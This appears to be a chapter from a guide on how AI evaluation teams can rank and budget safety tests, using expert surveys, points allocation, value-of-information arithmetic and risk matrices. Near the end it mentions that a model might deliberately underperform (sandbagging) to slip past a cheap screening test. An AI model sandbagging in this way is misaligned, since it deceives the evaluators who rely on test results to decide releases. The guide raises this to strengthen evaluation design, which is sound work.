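Experts will also find some sets uncomfortable to judge, such as A B C D, which contains the tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks, operating without supervision and deception. An expert may refuse to call any of these "least important", or may pick one almost at random. The question "Which of these would you postpone first if you couldn't run them all?" is easier to answer honestly because it doesn't imply that any of the tests is unimportant. As with rankings, experts should be able to mark a choice as arbitrary, and the organisers should treat tests as tied when many experts mark the choice between them this way.

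Like ranks, best-worst scores measure only how items compare with each other. In a balanced design they always average zero, so even a list of eight pointless tests would have a top scorer. The score of −0.44 for discriminatory output means that experts usually preferred other tests on this list, but it doesn't mean the test is worthless.

### Fixing a zero point

To find out whether the items are worth doing at all, organisers can ask after each set whether all, some or none of them are. An answer of "all" or "none" settles every item in the set. "Some" shows only that the item the expert picked as best is worth doing and the one picked as worst isn't. A quicker option is to ask one yes-or-no question about each item at the end of the survey.

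The analyst can then treat "not worth doing" as an extra item in the choice model, with its strength fixed at 1. An expert should say yes to an item of strength s with probability s/(s + 1). If A has a strength of 9 and G has a strength of 3, experts should call A worth doing 90% of the time and G 75% of the time. On another list, where the strengths are 0.3 and 0.1, those figures would be 23% and 9%. A is three times as strong as G in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from the best-worst picks alone whether most of the tests on a list are worthwhile or worthless.

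Experts could read "worth doing" as worth an hour of someone's time or worth delaying a release, so organisers should state what running the test would involve. Organisers can also include a low-value item for comparison. Any test that scores below it needs a good reason to stay on the list.

The extra question can also have a ceiling effect. If all ten experts say yes to all eight tests, the team learns only that every test is above the threshold. The best-worst picks still put the tests in order, and the team knows from the yes answers that any test it drops will be one the panel wanted.

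## Dividing a fixed budget among items

Experts make best-worst picks without considering how much work each test takes. The resulting scores also can't show whether the biological-weapons test deserves slightly more effort than the deception test or three times as much. A team planning 100 staff-days needs to know both, and asking the experts to divide a fixed budget among the tests can help.

The simplest version is points allocation, in which each expert divides a fixed total, usually 100 points, among the items. *Choosing a Suitable Requirement Prioritization Method* (2024), a survey of ways to decide which software features to build first, also calls it cumulative voting. An expert who considers four items equally important gives each one 25 points. If she gives one of them 40, the other three share the remaining 60.

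### What points add to a ranking

Suppose the ten experts in the invented example divide 100 points each among the eight tests:

| Test | Cost in staff-days | Average points | Points per staff-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Biological-weapons assistance | 40 | 24 | 0.60 |
| B. Cyberattack capability | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| D. Deception | 25 | 15 | 0.60 |
| C. Operating without supervision | 30 | 11 | 0.37 |
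| E. Resistance to jailbreaks | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| H. Harmful advice to people in distress | 25 | 9 | 0.36 |
| G. Discriminatory output | 15 | 6 | 0.40 |
| F. Privacy leaks | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The points show how far apart the items are, which a ranking does not. D is four points ahead of C, while C, E and H are within two points of one another. If the team has to drop one of those three, the panel has little preference about which.

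However, the size of the gaps depends partly on the method. *Elicitation and Context Effects in Judgments* compares points allocation with rating each item separately. Ratings fall in a nearly straight line from the top item to the bottom one, while allocated points fall steeply at first and then level off. The same opinions could therefore give A a modest lead with one method and a large lead with the other. Readers can reasonably conclude from the table that the panel puts A well ahead of F, but not that A matters 4.8 times as much.

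Points may also be less repeatable than ratings. *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods* (Bottomley, Doyle and Green, 2000) compared the two, and a follow-up, *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2001), calls rating the "champion" of that comparison. But reliability is a poor guide when ratings bunch at the top, because an expert who rates every test 9 both times is perfectly consistent without setting any priorities.

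The follow-up also tried a format that needs less arithmetic, in which people give the most important item 100 and rate the others relative to it. An analyst can then rescale the answers to add up to 100. This is easier on a long list, but the format no longer forces a choice because an expert can give all eight tests 100.

Organisers need to tell the panel what a point stands for. One expert may treat 24 points as a measure of importance, and another may treat them as 24 of the 100 staff-days. If the team allocated staff-days according to the averages above, it would start every test and finish none. For example, A would get 24 of the 40 days it needs, and F would get five of its 15.

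### Buying whole tests

If a test produces nothing useful until it is complete, the team has to choose whole tests. It can look for the set with the most points that fits within the available staff-days. With 100 days, that set is A, B and D, which has 59 points and takes 95 days. Three other sets tie for second place with 55 points: A, B and C; A, B, F and G; and A, D, E and G.

Choosing the tests with the most points per day first is a useful shortcut, and it gives the right answer here. It can fail when a long test doesn't fit in the remaining days. With only 65 days, the team would choose B, have no room for A, then choose D and end up with 35 points. A and D together take 65 days and give 39 points. Eight tests have only 256 possible combinations, so a spreadsheet can check them all.

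Adding up points assumes that each test is worth the same whatever else the team runs. That is doubtful for A and E, since testing for biological-weapons assistance may involve many of the same jailbreaks. If the two tests overlap, running both is worth less than their combined 34 points.

Another option is to tell the experts how many staff-days each test takes and ask each expert to choose a set of tests that takes no more than 100 staff-days in total. The organisers then count how many experts chose each test. Unlike in a choose-three question, A uses as much of the budget as D and F together, so the experts have to decide whether it is worth that many staff-days.

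These purchases take account of how many days each test needs, but they don't show how much more important one test is than another, because an expert either buys a test or doesn't. They can also favour tests that need few days. Someone who has bought A and B might add F and G just to use up the remaining 30 days. If the estimate of days for a test changes, the organisers have to ask everyone again, whereas they can reuse points that the experts gave for importance alone.

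### Half-depth tests

Many evaluations can run at less than full depth, for example with fewer attack attempts or fewer outside specialists. Suppose a half-depth version of each test takes half the staff-days. The best plan then depends on how much of the test's value the team gets for that half:

| Share of a test's points earned at half depth | Best plan for 100 days | Total points |
|---|---|---|
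| 40% | A, B and D in full | 59 |
| 60% | A and B in full; D, E and G at half depth | 62.6 |
| 70% | All eight at half depth | 70 |

If half the work on a test gives 70% of its value, the first half of even the least popular test is worth more per day than the second half of any other, so the team should spread its time across the whole list. If half the work gives only 40%, a half-finished test is worth less per day than the same test finished, and the original plan is still the best.

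These shares are invented. A real team would need to estimate how much each test would reveal in a given amount of time, because a ranking of the eight tests doesn't include that information. A few days of checking for discriminatory output might reveal most of what a longer test would, while a biological-weapons test could need weeks of preparation before it produces any result. The people who run the tests are probably better placed to make these estimates than a general panel.

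### Valuing the next day of work

Experts can instead state how much each additional unit of time or money would be worth for each item, known as its marginal value. One expert might value successive blocks of ten staff-days like this:

| Test | First 10 days | Next 10 days | Next 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Biological-weapons assistance | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| B. Cyberattack capability | 9 | 5 | 2 |
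| D. Deception | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The team spends each block where it is worth most. With 40 days, it gives 20 to A and ten each to B and D. If it gets another ten days, it gives them to B. The table gives a plan for budgets of different sizes and shows diminishing returns, which neither a ranking nor a single points total does.

This procedure works only when the values fall along each row. If a test needs 20 days of preparation before it finds anything, its first two blocks are worth nothing by themselves, and the team would never reach the valuable third one. The organisers have to offer such a test as a single 30-day block.

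### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses marginal valuations to recommend grants, many of them to AI safety organisations. The money comes mainly from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. In the 2025 round, twelve evaluators called "recommenders" each assessed every application by drawing up a function that showed how much further funding would be worth (SFF, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). They revised these functions after discussing them. Tallinn set similar functions for how much money he wanted each recommender to direct.

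Zvi Mowshowitz, who served as a recommender, describes in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) how the software combined the recommenders' valuations. It simulated the recommenders taking turns. On each turn, it gave $1,000 of one recommender's money to the application that person then valued most, given the money already allocated, until every recommender's share ran out.

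The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) states that the process generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. One enthusiastic supporter therefore helps an application more than broad approval does. To give the average some influence, the fund adds a simulated recommender whose valuations are the mean of the other recommenders' valuations.

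Two grants from 2025 show how differently the money can build up:

| Organisation | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |

Recommenders are grouped into tracks, two of which have a special focus. Nearly all of the first grant came from the three people on the Freedom track, and most of the second came from the simulated average.

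The fund's figures show where each group's money went, which can differ from what the group valued. A group with a zero in this table may still have thought highly of the organisation. Larks, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a recommender's favourites may all receive money from someone else first.

The same valuations can be used to divide a larger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports simulations of adding $5 million and $15 million to the fund's budget. With an extra $5 million, SecureBio, which works on biological threats, would have received $780,000 more, and METR, which evaluates AI models, would have received $220,000 more. With an extra $15 million, SecureBio would have received $950,000 more and METR $1.21 million more. No single ranking could express this reversal, though part of it may have occurred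 because the fund used a different rule to divide the last $10 million among the recommenders.

The fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025 and expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in its 2026 round, so the method can handle real decisions with many options. Its documents don't compare the grants with those another method would have chosen, so they aren't evidence that the decisions were better. The valuations were also hurried. Zvi had well over 100 charities to assess and read most applications only once.

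An evaluation team could copy the process by giving each of its ten experts ten staff-days to divide among the tests. But even the smallest test in the example takes 15 staff-days, so no expert could cover one alone, and the team could end up with several tests that have only some of the days they need. The process suits work that the team can do in small steps. For tests that have to be run whole, the team needs an extra rule, such as returning the days to the experts if a test doesn't receive enough to run.

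### Quadratic voting

With an ordinary points system, an expert can put all 100 points on one test. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), which covers voting on public spending, presents this as an advantage because a minority can concentrate its influence on the issues it cares about most. On a small expert panel, this freedom also gives one determined specialist a lot of power.

In quadratic voting, each additional vote for the same item takes more credits than the last. Each expert gets a budget of credits, and casting v votes for one item uses v² credits. The first vote takes one credit, the second takes three more, and the third takes five more. With 100 credits, an expert can cast ten votes for one item or five votes for each of four items.

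Suppose a privacy specialist in a quadratic vote spends all 100 credits on test F and gets ten votes. Four colleagues spend 25 credits each on test D and get five votes each, or 20 in total. D gets twice as many votes as F because its support comes from more people. With ordinary points, the two tests would tie at 100.

Advocates of a fixed budget also want to prevent exaggeration. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting* argues that ordinary surveys give people an incentive to "shout" by choosing the strongest option, because they give up nothing by doing so. IAST's *How much do voters care about policies?*, an account of research at the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse, calls this the "abundance problem". Asking people which issues matter to them personally should, in theory, have the same problem, because they can say every issue does.

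Some experimental evidence supports quadratic voting over ordinary scales. Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) describes experiments in which people gave their preferences among options, then said how much of a possible $35 prize they would donate to each. Answers from quadratic surveys matched the donations significantly better than answers on an agree-disagree scale. Medium and large credit budgets worked better than small ones.

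The lab also asks whether the benefit came from the quadratic cost or just from the limited budget. If it was the budget, ordinary points might work nearly as well and would be easier to explain. The comparison may also have favoured the quadratic survey, because dividing a prize among charities is itself a budgeting task.

The main drawback of quadratic voting for an AI panel is that it weakens every concentrated vote, including one from a specialist who knows about a danger the others have missed. The votes also don't reflect how many staff-days each test takes, so the organisers still have to compare the two.

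### The pull towards equal shares

People who divide a budget tend to spread it too evenly. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 783 people in the United States to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters, any of which would end humanity. Participants saw the chance of each disaster and how much spending would reduce it. The chance of surviving all three was

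S = (s₁ + a₁v₁)(s₂ + a₂v₂)(s₃ + a₃v₃)

where s is the chance of surviving a disaster with no spending, v is the amount spent on it, and a is the improvement per dollar. The researchers could therefore calculate the best possible division and compare it with people's answers.

Participants divided the money too evenly. Entropy, which is 0 if all the money goes to one disaster and about 1.10 if the three get equal shares, averaged 1.03 for their divisions and 0.83 for the best ones. Participants did give more to disasters where money could help more, but they gave too little to those with the lowest chance of survival. Rewording the task to emphasise survival did not correct this.

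The participants were members of the public working with invented numbers, so experts might do better. The paper also describes the bias in terms of average allocations. If one expert gives everything to A and another gives everything to B, their average is even although neither divided the budget. Organisers should therefore look for this bias in individual answers. On a list of eight tests, the clearest sign is that an expert gives nearly every test 12 or 13 points.

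An even split can also be an honest answer. An expert may think that the tests matter about equally, or that the first few days on each are the most valuable. A follow-up question can help separate these cases. If an expert gives A 14 points and F and G 11 each, her points imply that F and G together are worth more than A, and the organisers can ask whether she would really run those two instead of A. Asking experts to rank the tests before assigning points might also help, since they would then start from their own order rather than from equal shares.

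### Headings and groups

If people lean towards equal shares, the result depends on how the questionnaire groups the tests. Suppose it puts the eight tests under three headings: misuse (A, B and E), autonomy (C and D), and social harm (F, G and H). An expert who splits her points equally among the headings, and then equally within each one, gives F 11 points. If the organisers merge misuse and autonomy into a single heading, "dangerous capabilities", she gives F 17 points, even though her opinion of privacy testing hasn't changed.

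Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, call this partition dependence. They found it when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread pleasant experiences over time and chose from a menu. Small changes in presentation altered how people grouped the options. The effect varied between people. When other researchers closely repeated the experiment in which people chose candy from several bowls, adults showed no sign of it.

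The tendency to divide resources too equally is hard to remove where it occurs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Medical Resources Allocated Equally Across Groups, but More Efficiently Across Individuals* describes experiments in which people shared scarce medical resources too equally between groups of patients. The effect was no smaller when the researchers changed the group labels, used meaningless labels, or removed identifying details about the patients. Williams (2020) reports that strong effects remained even when people saw both possible ways of grouping the options.

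A warning about the headings is therefore unlikely to be enough. The organisers can remove the headings and show the tests in random order, although experts may still group the tests mentally. They can also give each half of the panel a different grouping and compare the total points for each subject. If social harm gets 20 points from one half and 35 from the other, the grouping is a likely cause, and the team shouldn't rely on either figure. With only five experts in each half, only a large difference would mean much. Splitting one item into several when drawing up the list affects the totals in a similar way.

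### Rounding to convenient numbers

Experts often answer in fives and tens, which is easy to see in the raw data. The effect of this rounding depends mainly on the length of the list. With eight tests, the average share is 12.5 points, and rounding errors partly cancel out across ten experts, though they could still erase or reverse the one-point gap between F and G. With 50 tests, the average share is two points, and an expert who rounds to the nearest five would give most tests zero.

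*Choosing a Suitable Requirement Prioritization Method* identifies long lists as the method's main problem and mentions increasing the number of points as a remedy. A total of 1,000 lets experts make finer distinctions, but some will round to 50 instead of five. It is usually better to shorten the list first, or to have experts divide points among a few subjects and then within each one, though choosing the subjects brings back the grouping problem. A form that shows the points remaining would at least remove the temptation to round just to reach the right total.

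### Strategic answers

An expert can also give her own field more points than she thinks it deserves. On a panel of ten, each expert's points count for a tenth of every average. If one expert moves 25 points from the deception test (D) to the test for operating without supervision (C), D's average falls from 15 to 12.5 and C's rises from 11 to 13.5. The best plan for 100 days then changes from A, B and D to A, B and C.

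There is little direct evidence of how often experts move points away from items they expect others to support, but SFF's process is a related example. Zvi gave much less weight to projects that recruit and train new talent, partly because he expected other recommenders to prioritise them. He also held back from METR, whose work he admired, because it could raise money elsewhere. This was a sensible way to spend limited funds, and he was open about it, but his valuations no longer measured only how good he thought each organisation was. An AI expert who expects everyone else to support the biological-weapons test could likewise move her points to something less popular.

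Applicants can act strategically too. Zvi explains that under the fund's earlier method, asking for $500,000 made it easier to get the first $100,000. In 2024, recommenders could draw valuations that dropped sharply after a certain amount, which reduced this advantage. People who propose AI tests may have a similar reason to ask for more days than they need, so someone else should check their estimates.

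To check whether experts overweight their own fields, the organisers can compare the points each expert gives her field with the points the others give it. If the gap is large, they should ask for her reasons before discounting her answer. Collecting all the answers before showing anyone the results makes it harder for experts to adjust their answers to match one another's. Using the median for each test limits the influence of one extreme answer, though the medians may not add up to 100.

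### Dividing 100% among levels of harm

In the study of 24 AI risks by Saeri and colleagues, experts also divided 100 percentage points, but among five levels of harm for each risk separately. Unlike points allocated among items, these percentages express an expert's uncertainty about a single risk, such as a 10% chance that it causes catastrophic harm and a 90% chance that it causes something milder.

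An expert who divides 100% among the possible outcomes of each risk separately can give every risk the same percentages. She could, for example, give all 24 risks a 60% chance of catastrophe. Asking for percentages instead of ratings is therefore not enough to give an organiser a priority order. In points allocation, she divides a single total of 100 points among all the risks.

A bias towards equal shares can also distort these percentages. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* describes it as a bias towards the "ignorance prior", which gives every category the same probability. With five levels of harm, that would be 20% each, so the bias would raise any estimate of catastrophe that would otherwise be below 20%. Organisers could check for it by merging the two mildest levels for half the panel. The equal share for that half would be 25%, so if its estimates of catastrophe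 are higher, the categories are probably influencing the answers.

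## Weighing importance against cost and what a test would change

Even if a panel's points accurately show how important each test is, they may be a poor guide to which tests to run, because a team may already know enough about the most serious danger on the list to act without running the test.

### Five judgements inside one word

An expert who calls a test critical could be thinking of any of these:

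| Judgement | Question |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | How likely is it that the model has this problem? |
| Severity | How much harm would follow if it did and nobody acted? |
| Detection | How often would the test find the problem, and how often would it raise a false alarm? |
| Cost | How many staff-days does the test take? |
| Effect on decisions | Would any result alter what the team does? |

One person can rarely answer all five questions. Biology specialists can judge severity, the staff who run the tests know most about detection and cost, and whoever approves the release knows what a bad result would change. Organisers can put each question to the people best placed to answer it instead of asking the whole panel for one rating.

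How well a test detects a danger is easy to overlook, because even a grave danger can have a weak test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that developers can't ethically check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they can only use weaker evidence, such as whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

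*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends designing tests around the decisions they will inform and a specific account of how harm could occur. Published priorities can lack that detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 10% for prioritising severe and probable risks, because the developer stated a general preference for high-risk areas without justifying in detail why it chose them.

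### The value of information

The value of information is how much running a test before a decision improves the expected result. Suppose a company is about to release a model. If the model is dangerous and the company releases it without safeguards, the loss is 100, measured in millions of dollars or any other unit that fits both losses and safeguards. Safeguards prevent that loss but cost 20, whether or not the model is dangerous.

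If the model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, releasing it without safeguards has an expected loss of 30, so the company does better to pay 20 for safeguards. A perfect test would let the company add safeguards only if the model is dangerous, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6. The test is therefore worth 20 − 6 = 14.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose this one flags 80% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of safe ones (its specificity), and the company adds safeguards only when the test flags the model:

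| Model | Result | Chance | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Flagged | 0.24 | 20 | 4.8 |
| Dangerous | Cleared | 0.06 | 100 | 6.0 |
| Safe | Flagged | 0.07 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Safe | Cleared | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | | **12.2** |

The expected loss falls from 20 to 12.2, so this test is worth 7.8.

If the chance of danger is 90%, the company would again add safeguards if it had no test. A perfect test would save the 20 only in the one case in ten where the model is safe, so it is worth 2. The imperfect test is worth nothing, because even after it cleared the model, the chance of danger would be 67% and the company would add safeguards anyway.

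| Chance of danger | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Release unguarded | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10% | Release unguarded | 8 | 4.6 |
| 20% | Either | 16 | 11.2 |
| 30% | Add safeguards | 14 | 7.8 |
| 50% | Add safeguards | 10 | 1 |
| 90% | Add safeguards | 2 | 0 |

Both tests are worth most at 20%, where the company has no reason to prefer either choice.

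A more serious danger can make the same test less useful. If the loss from an unguarded release doubles to 200 and the chance of danger stays at 30%, the value of the imperfect test drops from 7.8 to 1.8. The company now loses twice as much when the test misses a dangerous model, so a clear result saves it much less on average. Lower sensitivity also reduces the test's value. With the original loss of 100, a test that catches only half of dangerous models is worth 0.6.

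These figures leave out the cost of the test. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, subtract a study's cost from its value to get its net benefit. If the imperfect test costs 3, its net benefit is 4.8 when the chance of danger is 30%, but −2 when the chance is 50%. As a quick check, a test that costs more than a perfect test would be worth can't be worth running for this decision, however accurate it is.

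### When every result leads to the same decision

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to test a patient or just start treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method with two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, a doctor wouldn't treat the patient even after a positive test, and above the upper one, a doctor would treat even after a negative test. A test result can change the decision only when the probability is between the two.

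For the AI company, let C be the cost of safeguards on a safe model, and B the net saving from safeguards on a dangerous one:

Lower threshold = (1 − specificity) × C / [(1 − specificity) × C + sensitivity × B]

Upper threshold = specificity × C / [specificity × C + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

Here C is 20 and B is 100 − 20 = 80, so the thresholds are 2/66, or 3%, and 18/34, or 53%. If the test has a cost, the useful range is narrower.

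People may combine these quantities badly in their heads, even when their estimates of each are reasonable. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda that de Rooij and colleagues review, participants said on average that they would start tuberculosis treatment without further tests at a 52.5% chance of disease. Their own estimates of the benefits and harms implied a threshold of 2.8%, close to the 2.7% calculated from published figures.

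The health workers may also have cared about something the calculation left out, such as feeling more regret over harm they caused than over harm they failed to prevent. Even with cost and regret included, the calculated threshold rose only to 11.9%, far below 52.5%. This is a reason to ask the experts on an AI panel for the separate estimates, do the arithmetic afterwards, and then ask them about any result that surprises them.

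In the invented example of eight tests, the panel gave the most points to test A, biological-weapons assistance. If the company already puts its full biological safeguards on every new model and would keep them whatever A found, A's result would change nothing about this release. Dropping A frees 40 staff-days, and tests B, D, E and H (cyberattacks, deception, jailbreaks and harmful advice) together take exactly 100. They total 54 points, fewer than the 59 for the earlier plan of A, B and D, but 24 of those 59 were for A, whose result nobody would use.

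Before dropping A, the team should check that it has considered every possible response. Perhaps there is a 5% chance that the model is so capable that the safeguards would fail, causing a loss of 500. The company could avoid that by withholding the model, at a loss of 60. Without a test, releasing with safeguards has an expected loss of 20 + 0.05 × 500 = 45, so the company would release. A perfect test for this extreme case would reduce the expected loss to 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 22. The test is worth 23 because its result could now change the company's decision. The law may also require test A, whatever it is worth to the team.

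### Weighing a change instead of a label

Decision analysts use swing weighting to stop people from giving a criterion a high weight just because it sounds important. Experts judge how much it would matter to move from the worst realistic outcome on that criterion to the best. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, British government guidance on comparing policy options, gives the example of buying a family car. Safety matters a great deal, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should have little weight in the decision.

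Suppose a team is choosing between two evaluation plans:

| | Dangerous biological abilities detected | Dangerous cyber abilities detected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 90% | 40% |
| Plan Q | 85% | 80% |

On each criterion, the better plan scores 100 and the worse one scores 0. If the experts call biological risk three times as important as cyber risk, and the analyst uses that ratio directly as weights of 75% and 25%, plan P wins 75 to 25.

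But the plans differ by only 5 percentage points on biological risk and by 40 on cyber risk. If each point of biological detection is worth three points of cyber detection, the two swings are worth 5 × 3 = 15 and 40 × 1 = 40. The weights become 15/55 (27%) for biological risk and 40/55 (73%) for cyber risk, and plan Q wins by 73 to 27, even though the experts still consider biological risk three times as important.

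Organisers first ask which swing matters most and give it 100. The experts then judge the others against it, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50. The same question works for a list of tests. The worst realistic outcome of skipping test A might be relying on last month's result for a nearly identical model, while for test B it might be knowing nothing about how the model uses hacking tools it has just gained access to. An expert could give 20 to a new biological test and 100 to a cyber test while still believing a biological attack would be worse.

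Experts need practice with swing weights. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, found that students said they understood the method and then went back to weighing importance alone. The experiments by von Nitzsch and Weber described earlier support the same conclusion.

Parnell and Trainor's remedy is a grid with importance along the top and the size of the change down the side. The group places every criterion in a cell before anyone assigns weights, and a criterion that is higher than another on both scales must get the larger weight. The US Army used such a grid when it assessed about 100 installations for possible closure. Three experienced analysts needed several hours to define the grid's two scales, so the method suits a few major choices better than a list of 60 small ones.

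They also describe a procedure for groups. Each person divides 100 points among the criteria, and those with unusual answers explain them. The group votes again until it agrees on an order, then votes on the weights. Parnell and Trainor record any remaining disagreement and check whether it would change the final choice. Even small disagreements can matter. In the British guidance's worked example, changing the weights by no more than ten percentage points turns a lead of 85 to 78.5 into a loss of 82.5 to 83.

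### Ties and reversals in risk matrices

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid whose cells carry labels such as low, medium and high risk. A matrix is quick to fill in, but Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

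One reason is that wide bands create ties. Suppose one cell covers likelihoods from 10% to 50% and losses from $1 billion to $100 billion. A 10% chance of losing $1 billion and a 50% chance of losing $100 billion get the same label, although the second has 500 times the expected loss.

The labels can also put hazards in the wrong order, especially when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain this with Cox's two-by-two matrix. A hazard is high risk if both its frequency and severity are high, low risk if both are low, and medium otherwise. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" means above 0.5, and each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75:

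| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Label | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |

Hazard Y has four times the risk of hazard X but gets the lower label. Under these assumptions, every medium hazard carries less risk than every low one. Cox calls a matrix "worse than useless" in such cases, because choosing at random would give better results.

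Vatanpour and colleagues tested this on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were rarer, and risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. But no infection rated "low" posed a greater risk than one rated "medium". The researchers found such a reversal only after adding invented data points that followed the same general pattern. They would still use risk matrices to aid discussion, as long as the labels don't determine the decision.

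Organisers who must use a risk matrix can at least make its scales clearer. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, which found that a matrix wasn't always easier to understand than a short text. When each step on a scale was five times as large as the one before, labelling the steps 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 helped. Even a clear matrix covers only likelihood and severity, so it doesn't show whether a test is accurate, affordable or likely to change a decision.

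### A survey of importance and tractability

Asking about one more of these judgements can separate items that importance ratings leave bunched together. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers about 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, and 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated how far they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

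- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk that AI causes more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The team multiplied each area's two averages to get a "promise" score. Seventy-six areas had enough ratings to score:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
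|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 |
| Evaluating deception, persuasion and related behaviour | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 |
| Supply chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 41 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |

Forty of the 76 areas averaged at least 4 on importance, but only 15 averaged at least 4 on both questions. Answers to the second question clearly had a large effect on the ranking, since deception evaluations and access control tied on importance but ended up 41 places apart.

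Low tractability here means that $10 million probably wouldn't achieve much in two years. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments fund areas such as access control on a larger scale. An AI test could likewise seem not worth running with ten staff-days of work but worthwhile with 40, so the organisers should state the amount of work when they ask experts to rate it.

The exact ranks are fragile because each average comes from three to 16 people. Cyber evaluations ranked fifth, with four ratings on each question. If one of the four experts had rated their importance two points lower, they would have fallen to a tie for 14th. The published list of the 15 most promising areas also departs from the team's stated rule that average importance and tractability must both be at least 4. It includes two areas with tractability averages below 4 and leaves out two areas that qualify.

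The other 29 areas, including every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, had too few ratings to score. They are missing from the ranking because of who responded, so their absence doesn't mean that experts considered them unimportant.

Multiplying two agreement scores is also much cruder than calculating the value of information. A 4 on tractability doesn't mean twice as much progress as a 2, and an area that everyone rates 1 on tractability still gets a positive promise score. The method is good enough to sort a long list into rough groups. A team could then estimate probabilities and losses for the few tests near the cutoff.

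### Choosing evaluations on a limited budget

Regulators need a similar method to decide which tests they can fairly demand. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate serious risks, and EU law requires such demands to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) turns this principle into three conditions for choosing a test. The test must provide a minimum amount of information about the risk, it must be no more burdensome than any equally informative test, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. Burden includes computing power, staff time and disruption to the company's business.

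They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but a pass is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could require the cheap test first and a costlier one only if there are signs of higher risk.

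In the eight-test example, if a five-day screening test has a 60% chance of ruling out a biological-weapons risk, screening first takes 5 + 0.4 × 40 = 21 days on average, compared with 40 for running test A straight away. But there is a 40% chance that the team will need all 45 days, so it should decide beforehand which other test to take the extra time from. Screening could also miss the risk if the model deliberately underperforms, which is known as sandbagging, because a model that fails the easy test isn't given the harder one.

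Mougan and colleagues say it is still an open challenge to measure how much information a test provides and weigh that against its burden. Their measure also covers only part of the value of information as calculated above, because a test can reveal a great deal about a risk without changing what anyone does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise lists as unresolved how far companies can rely on capability tests for decisions about risk.

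Researchers have made more progress on dividing effort within a single test. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for testing AI agents in many scenarios. Researchers first score how serious a failure would be in each scenario, and the method updates its estimate of how likely failure is as results come in. It runs most trials where serious failures seem most likely, but still tries scenarios where the likelihood of failure is uncertain. With 6% of the full trial budget, it found 86% of what a perfectly informed tester could have found, and 3.5 times as much as spreading the same number of trials evenly.

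The paper warns that wrong consequence scores could leave serious scenarios neglected, and that a scenario with few trials can't be considered safe because it hasn't been properly examined. The method also needs many quick, repeatable trials. A panel choosing among eight long tests has no early results to learn from, although a day or two of pilot work on each could provide some.

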